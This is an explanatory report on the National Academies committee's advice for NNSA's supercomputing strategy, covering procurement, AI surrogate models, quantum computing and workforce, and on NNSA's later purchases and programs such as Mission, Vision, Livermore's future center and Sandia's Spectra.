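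The third strategy was to stop signing fixed-price contracts for products that do not yet exist. Under such a contract, a vendor promises a certain level of performance years ahead, using chips nobody has made yet. If the chips are late or slow, the vendor loses money and NNSA waits. The committee thought this had created undue risk for both sides and cited the technical and delivery problems of early exascale systems. It wanted NNSA and vendors to design systems together, with NNSA buying a product once the results justified it, on terms more rewarding for vendors. The Next Platform thought fixed prices had driven some companies away, and this approach would suit companies like them. But a fixed price gives a vendor a strong reason to finish, and without one, NNSA would need to use its go/no-go decisions to provide that incentive.

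### Whether NNSA could afford all three

The committee attached no dollar figure to this program. It said that the new approach would almost certainly require new skills, continuous prototyping and "substantially more investment than has been true in the past". In her slides, Yelick warned of "significant costs" for the "beat them" option and suggested finding other government partners. The National Academies' press release, *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With 'Business as Usual'* (Blatt, 2023), was less ambitious, stating that NNSA must either use the AI and cloud markets or design suitable systems with partners. Doing only one would cost much less than doing both.

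Custom hardware is expensive for a small buyer because the design costs the same however many chips are made. Suppose a chiplet costs $100 million to design, about a sixth of El Capitan's reported price. Spread over the roughly 45,000 processors in a machine that size, the design adds about $2,200 to the cost of each. For a company selling a million processors, it would add $100. The advice about partners matters because if two other agencies each bought as many chiplets as NNSA, the design would add only about $740 per processor.

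Money and skilled staff are more likely to limit NNSA than a lack of market power. The "join them" approach needs little market power, because NNSA would mostly take what the market offers. NNSA might also have real influence over a small chip designer, since a start-up with few customers can't ignore a $100 million contract the way NVIDIA can. Under the least expensive reading of the advice, NNSA would rely on AI hardware, pay for a few custom prototypes, and put one into production only if it is clearly better.

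### Research, and what a surrogate model can do

Recommendation 2 called for "high-risk, high-reward research" in applied mathematics, computer science and computational science. Finding 3 describes bold and sustained research investment as critical. The reason is weak scaling. If larger machines no longer shorten a hero calculation, the speedup has to come from better mathematics. The sub-recommendations cover applied mathematics, a broad in-house computer science program, AI, and quantum computing.

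The committee thought the laboratories' expertise was too narrow. The laboratories were among the world leaders in supercomputing, but popular tools such as Python and Julia had come mainly from elsewhere, and they had not historically been strong in machine learning or quantum algorithms. The committee also warned NNSA against counting software maintenance as research. The Exascale Computing Project, a joint Department of Energy effort, had produced the shared software for exascale machines, but the committee found no established plan to maintain it after the project ended (Finding 2.3).

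Much of the committee's interest in AI was in surrogate models. A surrogate is a fast approximation of a simulation, learned from examples of the simulation's inputs and outputs. Suppose a simulation takes a day, a laboratory can run 20 at once, and an uncertainty estimate needs 10,000 runs. The full set takes 500 days. Training a surrogate on 1,000 runs takes 50 days of simulation, after which the surrogate can approximate the remaining runs in seconds. The method is worthwhile only when the laboratory needs many more results than it has training runs.

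Training can also take too much computation. The full National Academies text gives an estimate of "hundreds of exaflop years" to train a surrogate for the three-dimensional evolution of a whole engineered system. An exaflop year is the computation a one-exaflop machine does in a year. El Capitan would take 55 years to do 100 exaflop years of computation at its Linpack speed, or six years at the speed it reached on the test with lower-precision numbers. Six years is about the time until NNSA buys its next leading machine.

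Trust is a bigger problem. NNSA establishes it through verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, validation checks that the equations describe reality, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be. A surrogate trained on simulations inherits their errors and adds its own. The committee pointed out that NNSA has little experimental data to check it against and the archive of nuclear tests will never grow. The decisions that matter most concern rare failures, where data are scarcest and behavior is often most nonlinear.

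If a surrogate is badly wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3/*p* checks. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 full simulations in which the surrogate makes no bad errors. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million, far more simulations than the laboratory hoped to avoid by using the surrogate. The committee concluded in Finding 3.7 that AI would "likely complement rather than replace" physics simulation.

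### How learned physics models have performed since

The committee's judgment about AI is now more than three years old. Researchers have since built foundation models for physics, which learn from many kinds of simulation and then adapt to new ones. *PhysiX* (2025) introduced one such model. It states that learned surrogates achieve speedups of several orders of magnitude but often need retraining when the geometry or physical constants change. Another model, presented in *Towards a Foundation Model for Partial Differential Equations Across Physics Domains* (2025), cut average error by more than 40%.

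That improvement was over earlier neural networks, not over conventional solvers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning had outperformed a standard method on fluid equations, and found that 60 of them used a weak baseline.

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of whether these models learn general physics. Five kinds of model saw the first five frames of a simulation and predicted the next ten, for eight types of physics and 25 test conditions. Errors in the hardest conditions were seven to eight times those in familiar ones. The worst failures came when the time between frames fell outside the range used in training, even though the underlying equations were the same and a conventional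 solver would only have saved its results at different moments. Pretraining made accuracy worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of model and physics.

Los Alamos ran a test closer to its own work. In *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) took two models pretrained mostly on fluids and adapted them to 5,293 simulations of shocks in layered materials and about 200,000 of fracturing tungsten. Each model had to predict the final state from the first frame. Pretraining at most halved the error compared with training the same network from scratch on the same number of simulations, and the advantage shrank as training data increased. One model did worse on fracture with pretraining than without it. Both captured the overall pattern of damage, but their errors clustered at crack tips and junctions, where an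 engineer would probably most want accuracy.

The test cases came from the same collections as the training cases, so the two models were not even tested on unfamiliar materials. But they had only about 7 million and 21 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial AI models typically have. Much larger models might do better, although in the benchmark by Chu and colleagues, larger versions did worse than the smallest in a quarter of cases.

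AI's best result at the weapons laboratories came from combining it with conventional simulations and experiments. In December 2022, Livermore's National Ignition Facility produced more fusion energy from a target than its laser had delivered. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave this outcome a probability above 70%. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* puts it at 74%. According to the Livermore laboratory, the team ran large sets of simulations with HYDRA, a conventional physics code, and used repeated experiments on one design to estimate how much results vary. The learned model needed both the simulations and the experiments, which is what the committee meant by calling AI a complement.

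A single success is weak evidence that the 74% estimate was right, because ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely if the true chance was 74% as if it was 50%. The facility makes only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, according to a team member quoted by Gizmodo. Checking a predicted probability is much harder for weapons designers, who cannot test at all.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) addresses the VVUQ problem directly by applying conformal prediction to a fusion surrogate. In the basic method, the user ranks the model's errors on cases held out from training. With 99 such cases and a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin around each new prediction, and the true value will fall within that margin at least 90% of the time. The fusion version also widens the margin where the model's predictions are less certain.

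However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones set aside. For a target of 99.9%, the user must set aside at least 999 cases. On unfamiliar cases, surrogates can be "confidently wrong" (*Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation*, 2026), and a prediction that looks stable may still violate conservation laws. A weapon with aged or redesigned parts could easily be such a case.

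The public evidence so far supports the committee's position on surrogates. The committee paid less attention to using AI to write software that runs well on different machines, which it raised only as an open question. Engineers can test such software against the old version, and the physics remains explicit in the code, so most of the objections to surrogates do not apply. This use of AI could end up helping NNSA more than surrogates do.

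### Quantum computers as accelerators

Livermore gave the committee an ambitious timetable for quantum computing. It hoped to calculate material properties on hybrid machines in about ten years and to solve the main equations of its simulations on large error-corrected machines in about twenty. One attraction of quantum computers is that they could store large simulations compactly. Describing the state of *n* quantum bits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 30 quantum bits could in principle hold a simulation with a billion cells. But measuring them yields only 30 ordinary bits, and reading out every cell would take an enormous number of repeated runs. Quantum computers are therefore better suited to problems with a short answer, such as a single property of a material.

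The committee expected quantum computers to serve as special-purpose accelerators inside a conventional calculation. The formula that limited the gain from faster arithmetic also limits the gain from these accelerators. If a quantum processor does half of a calculation instantly, the whole calculation runs only twice as fast. Los Alamos told the committee that nobody had yet seen a practical speedup. In Recommendation 2.4, the committee therefore asked NNSA to keep investing in and tracking quantum computing as an additional tool. The committee's caution is more convincing because one member, Frederic Chong, was chief scientist for quantum software at Infleqtion, a quantum computing company.

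### Finding the people

Nearly all this advice depends on staff whom the laboratories struggle to hire. The committee attributed the difficulty to competition from industry, a shrinking supply of graduates, and trouble hiring diverse and international talent (Finding 4). In a 2021 survey of new American doctorates in computer science, 21% were in AI and machine learning, 2.9% in high-performance computing, 2.4% in hardware, and 0.5% in scientific computing. The "beat them" option would need people from the last three fields. A Department of Energy report that the committee quoted put starting pay for strong graduates at the big internet companies above $300,000 a year, many times what a laboratory could offer.

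In Recommendation 3, the committee asked NNSA to work with other agencies and universities on a national workforce strategy. The laboratories could not compete for staff on salary alone, so the committee wanted them to offer stable funding, less administrative work and time to think. It also wanted NNSA to expand existing training programs, including the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship, which places doctoral students at a national laboratory for 12 weeks. The committee believed the Department of Energy could double the size of the fellowship without lowering the quality of the fellows.

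Recruiting foreign researchers is the most difficult part of staffing the laboratories. Few American citizens enter graduate programs in science and engineering, and a growing share of computer science doctorates go to international students, but security rules restrict whom the laboratories may hire, host or work with. The committee acknowledged both the danger to secrets and the harm of missing the best candidate. In Recommendation 3.2, it told NNSA to attract foreign researchers and make them welcome "while thoughtfully managing the attendant national security risks", which largely restates the problem without solving it.

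One partial solution is to have foreign researchers work on the open mathematics and software that classified codes also use. But close co-design depends on knowing what slows a code down, and people who cannot see a classified code can't easily tell. Excluding foreign researchers has a drawback too. The committee noted that China's Thousand Talents Plan had attracted more than 7,000 people in its first decade, most of whom could presumably have found work elsewhere.

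## What NNSA did after the report

The committee presented its findings to reporters on April 14, 2023. By April 20, Rob Neely, who directed the ASC program at Livermore, had responded to the study in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Out of Phase With Supercomputers* (2023), which StatNano (2023) reposted. Neely said Livermore was "already well underway in implementing some of the NAS recommendations", mainly by expanding its partnerships with cloud providers. The laboratory and Amazon were exploring common interests in cloud computing and supercomputing.

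Neely explicitly tied these partnerships to the study. But the work with Amazon was already well under way six days after the study came out, so it must have started earlier. Much of what NNSA has done since is also hard to attribute to the study. It fits the committee's advice, but a good deal of it began before the study came out.

In slides for a March 2022 talk, *Computing Platform Strategy, Priorities, and Roadmap*, Lujan (2022) described ASC's strategy thirteen months before the study appeared. Lujan, who worked on supercomputing at Los Alamos, warned that trends in computing technology were working against the laboratories and proposed to "make the best of what industry offers, and shape tomorrow's technologies". Los Alamos and NVIDIA had already named leaders for a co-design partnership, and the laboratory was spending $80 million on a machine with NVIDIA's new processors, evidently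 the future Venado. This approach was effectively the "join them" strategy.

### The roadmap and the expert panel

The roadmap in Recommendation 1 had to cover classified problems, so NNSA may have kept both the roadmap and the expert review classified or internal. Public documents are therefore a poor guide to whether NNSA complied. NNSA's university program posted the full National Academies report on its website in September 2023, but that shows only that the report circulated.

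Parts of a plan are public. Neely said in 2023 that a new system would arrive at Los Alamos in four to five years and another at Livermore around 2030. NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) authorizes one year's work and lists targets for five years. It includes a score for the program's "Nuclear Weapons Simulation Capability Progress", with a target of 79% for fiscal 2025 and 100% for 2030. NNSA began reporting this score for fiscal 2022, so it was not a response to the committee. The score has an end point, which the committee's description of demand lacked. But Congress and vendors can't tell from a percentage how large a machine NNSA needs, and five years of targets fall short of the twenty years Congress had asked the committee to consider.

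### Mission and Vision

Neely's schedule already included the next large purchase when the study appeared. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) invited bids for a machine to be in service in 2027. The document contained no mandatory requirements, and the laboratory could decide later which of a bidder's technical options to include. This left bidders some room to offer what they expected to have ready, a small step toward the flexible contracts the committee wanted.

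HPE is the prime contractor for Mission and Vision, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Mission will replace Crossroads and do only classified work. Vision will build on Venado's work and serve unclassified research in materials, energy, medicine and other fields. Both will use NVIDIA's Vera processors, Rubin graphics processors and InfiniBand network, and can serve several groups of users at once. The laboratory expected both in 2027. By July 2026, NNSA expected full deployment in "2027 and 2028", so at least part of the work had slipped.

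This purchase is close to business as usual, with one prime contractor delivering a complete machine to replace an older one. The hardware follows the "join them" approach, because NVIDIA sells the same platform to AI companies. HPE's own network connects the American exascale machines, but Mission's network comes from NVIDIA. NNSA therefore still depends on one integrator and now relies more heavily on one chip company.

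The co-design also began before the study. Los Alamos traces it to Venado, and NVIDIA describes more than a decade of collaboration on processors. The committee may still have made this approach easier to defend.

HPE (2025) described the two machines as part of a $370 million investment by the Department of Energy. If that sum covers the full cost of both, they will together cost much less than the reported $600 million for El Capitan, so this purchase does not look like the larger investment the committee had in mind. Los Alamos did not announce payment terms, so outsiders can't tell whether NNSA moved away from fixed prices.

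Lujan's slides set a goal of cutting hero calculations that took six months in 2022 to six days, a thirtyfold speedup, and gave the laboratory six years to raise its efficiency by the same factor. Tests at Los Alamos had found a Crossroads node 8.57 times as fast as one from earlier systems. Los Alamos is now designing Mission and Vision for more than three times Crossroads' performance per processor and more than four times its memory per core. If the two speedups simply multiplied, they would come to about 26, and Los Alamos would nearly reach its target on time. But they may not multiply, because the first was measured on single nodes, the second is a design goal, and a hero calculation also depends on how fast thousands of nodes exchange data. HPE puts Mission's overall gain over its predecessor at fourfold, broadly consistent with the laboratory's goal.

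NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, has said that the new systems will help cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". Going from one month to one minute would be a speedup of about 43,000 times. A processor three or four times as fast would contribute very little of that, so nearly all of it would have to come from surrogate models or from automating work that people now do by hand.

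### Livermore's next center and the classified cloud

Livermore's plans differ much more from past practice. *HPC Center of the Future* (Gamblin, de Supinski and colleagues, 2024) is a draft of requirements for a center that the laboratory would assemble itself from several vendors' parts. Most of the equipment would arrive in fiscal years 2029 to 2031. Livermore would first pay for a few research proposals that could lead to products by 2029 or 2030. The draft presents this as a way to lower vendors' risk and attract more of them, which is very close to what the committee recommended.

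Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed the plan in *Future Generation High Performance Computing Center (FG-HPCC)* (2025), a request for information in which it asks companies what they could supply, without committing itself to anything. A large purchase might have five elements: a simulation machine, hardware for training and running AI models, computers for services that run continuously, storage, and a network to join them. Different companies could win different elements, and Livermore would run them all with open-source software. In answers to vendors, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) said they could also propose equipment partly or wholly off site.

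This approach most resembles integration at the laboratories, one of the committee's four ways to acquire a machine, but adds some cloud technology. It could weaken HPE's hold on NNSA's business, because a company that makes only storage or AI hardware could bid. But it would transfer risk to Livermore. The laboratory plans to accept each element based on how well it performs and how it interfaces with the others. If every element passes but the whole center runs slowly, Livermore will have to fix it, whereas today it can hold one prime contractor responsible.

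Livermore gave practical reasons for the change. In its current center, upgrading one part often means changing others, security rules tie machines to particular kinds of work, and users must choose a machine for each job. Livermore also disagreed somewhat with the committee about what slows its work down. The committee wanted to shorten the hero calculations. Livermore still expects to need orders of magnitude more computing, but it wrote that for complex workflows shared among several sites, running times are "not the main bottlenecks", at least not yet. People spend more time preparing models, moving data and coordinating the steps. A faster machine would do little to reduce that time, which may explain why so much of the plan concerns software.

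Amazon's role has grown well beyond the talks Neely described. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud built with Amazon Web Services for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes classified information on nuclear weapons design. It is the first cloud that NNSA has authorized to process such data across its enterprise. Its main purpose is to give the laboratories and production plants shared engineering tools, but NNSA also lists simulation and data analysis among its uses.

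The Amazon cloud fits the committee's preference for private over public clouds. But NNSA presented it as digital modernization and linked it to the Genesis Mission, a national program for AI in science that the president created by executive order in November 2025. Sharing tools among dispersed sites is also much easier for a cloud than running one simulation for months across thousands of closely connected nodes. The Amazon cloud changes how NNSA handles classified work, but so far it is not a substitute for the Mission supercomputer.

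### Memory research and test systems

NNSA's work on less conventional hardware also began before 2023. Its Advanced Memory Technology program pays companies to develop faster memory. Cerebras (2022), which makes AI chips the size of a silicon wafer, announced a contract in October 2022. Intel's followed in December, according to *Sandia, Intel seek novel memory tech to support stockpile mission* (Scientific Frontline, 2022). Thuc Hoang, then ASC's director, said the chosen technologies could deliver more than 40 times the application performance of NNSA's coming exascale systems. Memory research and prototype machines were already established lines of work when *ASC FY24 Implementation Plan* (Hoang, Neely and colleagues, 2023) set out ASC's work four months after the study.

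These contracts partly fill a gap in vendor research funding left by the Exascale Computing Project. *Exascale Computing Project History and Lessons Learned* (Kothe, 2025) reports that the project put more than $280 million of Department of Energy money into research at six vendors. Kothe, who directed the project, called the failure to continue this funding a missed opportunity. According to Potomac Officers Club, the Intel contract is part of an NNSA portfolio meant to keep such research going after the exascale effort.

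The memory work has produced a working chip. Sandia National Laboratories' *From early R&D to mature technology* describes this new kind of memory chip, which came from the Intel project, and the automated equipment Intel built to check it against its specifications and run standard memory tests. Sandia's *Sandia, AMD collaborate to improve stockpile mission* describes similar research on bandwidth and delay. Sandia's *Sandia and NVIDIA explore new advanced memory architectures* describes a second round, which NVIDIA has begun, on stacking memory directly on top of the processor. Stacking greatly shortens the distance data travels but makes the chips harder to cool. Passing memory tests is still far from meeting the fortyfold goal, which applies to whole applications running on whole machines.

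Sandia also builds test systems with chips from smaller companies. The largest effort is Spectra. *Sandia unveils Spectra, a reconfigurable supercomputer for nuclear stockpile simulations* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the system has 64 nodes and 128 accelerators from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. These chips reconfigure themselves while a program runs to suit its most important parts, and they use less time and energy moving data to and from memory.

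NextSilicon's chief executive claims up to ten times the performance at half the power, with no need to rewrite codes. Avoiding rewrites would matter a great deal to laboratories that have just spent a decade adapting their codes to graphics processors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* gives some support to the claim that codes need no rewriting, reporting that Spectra could run the HPCG benchmark and two physics codes on its first day. Those runs don't show that the codes run ten times faster, and Sandia said it would test how far the compatibility extends.

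NextSilicon's *Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance* (May 2026) reported that the machine had met every acceptance requirement. Stephen Nellis of Reuters described the tests as general supercomputing tests. Sandia was to decide in the fall of 2026 whether to move on to problems that closely resemble weapons work.

The people running these tests share much of the committee's worry. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's supercomputing team, told Nellis that the laboratory was under pressure from both computing and the supply chain and that looking ahead was "a bit stressful". James Laros, who leads the test program, said the aim was to keep options available in case the big chip companies shift their focus.

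In 2018, Sandia used an earlier test machine, Astra, to show that processors based on designs from Arm, then best known for phone chips, could handle large simulations. Six years later, Los Alamos installed Venado, a full-size machine that partly uses such processors. At the same pace, NextSilicon's chips would reach a full-size machine around 2031, at the end of Livermore's purchasing window.

NNSA's laboratories also have hardware from other small suppliers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Computing Collaborations* lists a Cerebras cluster called Kingfisher, and *Cornelis Networks Deploys Lynx Supercomputing Cluster at LLNL* (Jamison, 2026) reports a Livermore cluster with a Cornelis network. In all these projects, a company designs a product it hopes to sell widely, while NNSA pays for research or tests the result. This approach is cheaper and less ambitious than the committee's "beat them"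 strategy of designing chiplets for the weapons codes.

### AI and quantum research

The most visible change in NNSA's plans after the study was in AI. The fiscal 2025 implementation plan lists data science and AI as a separate line of work, which the fiscal 2024 plan does not. Given the timing, the change could reflect Recommendation 2 or, just as plausibly, the general excitement about AI in those years. Some of the change may also be relabeling, since the section on next-generation computing shrank from 19 pages to 15 when the new section appeared.

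Larger sums came from Congress and the White House. The budget law of July 2025 gave NNSA $115 million for AI, equal to about 13% of the $879.5 million the president had requested for ASC's operations in fiscal 2025. The Genesis Mission followed that November. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion program, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Most of those subjects lie outside the weapons program, so the $5 billion is a poor measure of what NNSA spends on AI for the stockpile.

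The clearest gains so far come from using AI to prepare simulations rather than replace them. Before a simulation, engineers remove small holes and rounded edges from a digital model, which can take hours or days. In its August 2025 newsletter, NNSA described a Sandia AI agent that carries out an instruction to remove such features in under a second. An engineer can inspect the simplified model before using it, so a mistake is much easier to catch than one in a surrogate's prediction. The agent is also directly relevant to the human delays that Livermore identified.

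In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. NNSA said it had gone from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline" and at lower cost. Because NNSA used three new methods at once, the result can't show how much AI contributed. But NNSA did test the vehicle physically, which the committee would have wanted for any design that relied on AI.

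Livermore expects simulations to generate the training data for the vast majority of its AI uses, because in many fields no other source can supply enough. Using more AI will therefore require more simulation, at least at first. This agrees with the committee's view that AI would complement physics codes.

NNSA's laboratories and the committee largely agreed about quantum computing from the start. Neely said in 2023 that quantum computers would not replace conventional ones for the main weapons codes in the next 10 to 15 years. Both implementation plans include a line called Beyond Moore's Law, a common heading for quantum and other unconventional machines. Sandia physicists have also worked with Google's quantum group. The committee asked for roughly this level of continued research in Recommendation 2.4.

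### The exascale software and the people who write it

The committee's warning in Finding 2.3 about the Exascale Computing Project's software was largely right. Kothe wrote in 2025 that the project had finished "with no formal next phase". The project had supported 76 software products, many of which other supercomputing centers also use.

After the project ended, the Department of Energy's science office funded the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software to support the project's software, according to the ASCR Facilities Software Task Force's *Post Exascale Software in the ASCR Facilities Ecosystem* (2025). The task force still found gaps, such as the lack of a common way for the science laboratories to package software so that it runs at every site. It recommended that the laboratories consider building a shared set of system software.

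That remedy came from the science office, not from NNSA. NNSA was less exposed to the problem because its weapons laboratories already maintain much of their own system software, including an operating system that all three use and the program that schedules jobs on El Capitan. Kothe's team had wanted steady funding like ASC's for the exascale software. NNSA's fiscal 2025 plan also added work on compilers and programming models, the tools that let one code run on different chips. Support for NNSA's own tools is therefore fairly secure, but its codes also use many open-source libraries from elsewhere.

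The end of the project also affected people. According to Kothe, the project had trained more than 1,000 researchers to program graphics processors. NNSA's laboratories compete with industry for people with those skills.

NNSA's most visible action on Recommendation 3, which concerns the workforce, was to renew its Predictive Science Academic Alliance Program, which funds simulation research and trains future laboratory staff. In 2025 it chose nine university centers for the program's fourth round. Florida, Michigan, MIT, Oregon State and Virginia will run the larger simulation centers. Brown, Michigan State, New Mexico and the University of California, San Diego will study narrower problems. The research also serves Recommendation 2 because it covers exascale simulation, machine learning, and verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ).

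For fiscal 2025, the president requested $23.3 million for these centers and the Computational Science Graduate Fellowship together, about 2.6% of the request for ASC's operations. Doubling the fellowship, which the committee thought possible, would therefore cost at most another $23.3 million a year.
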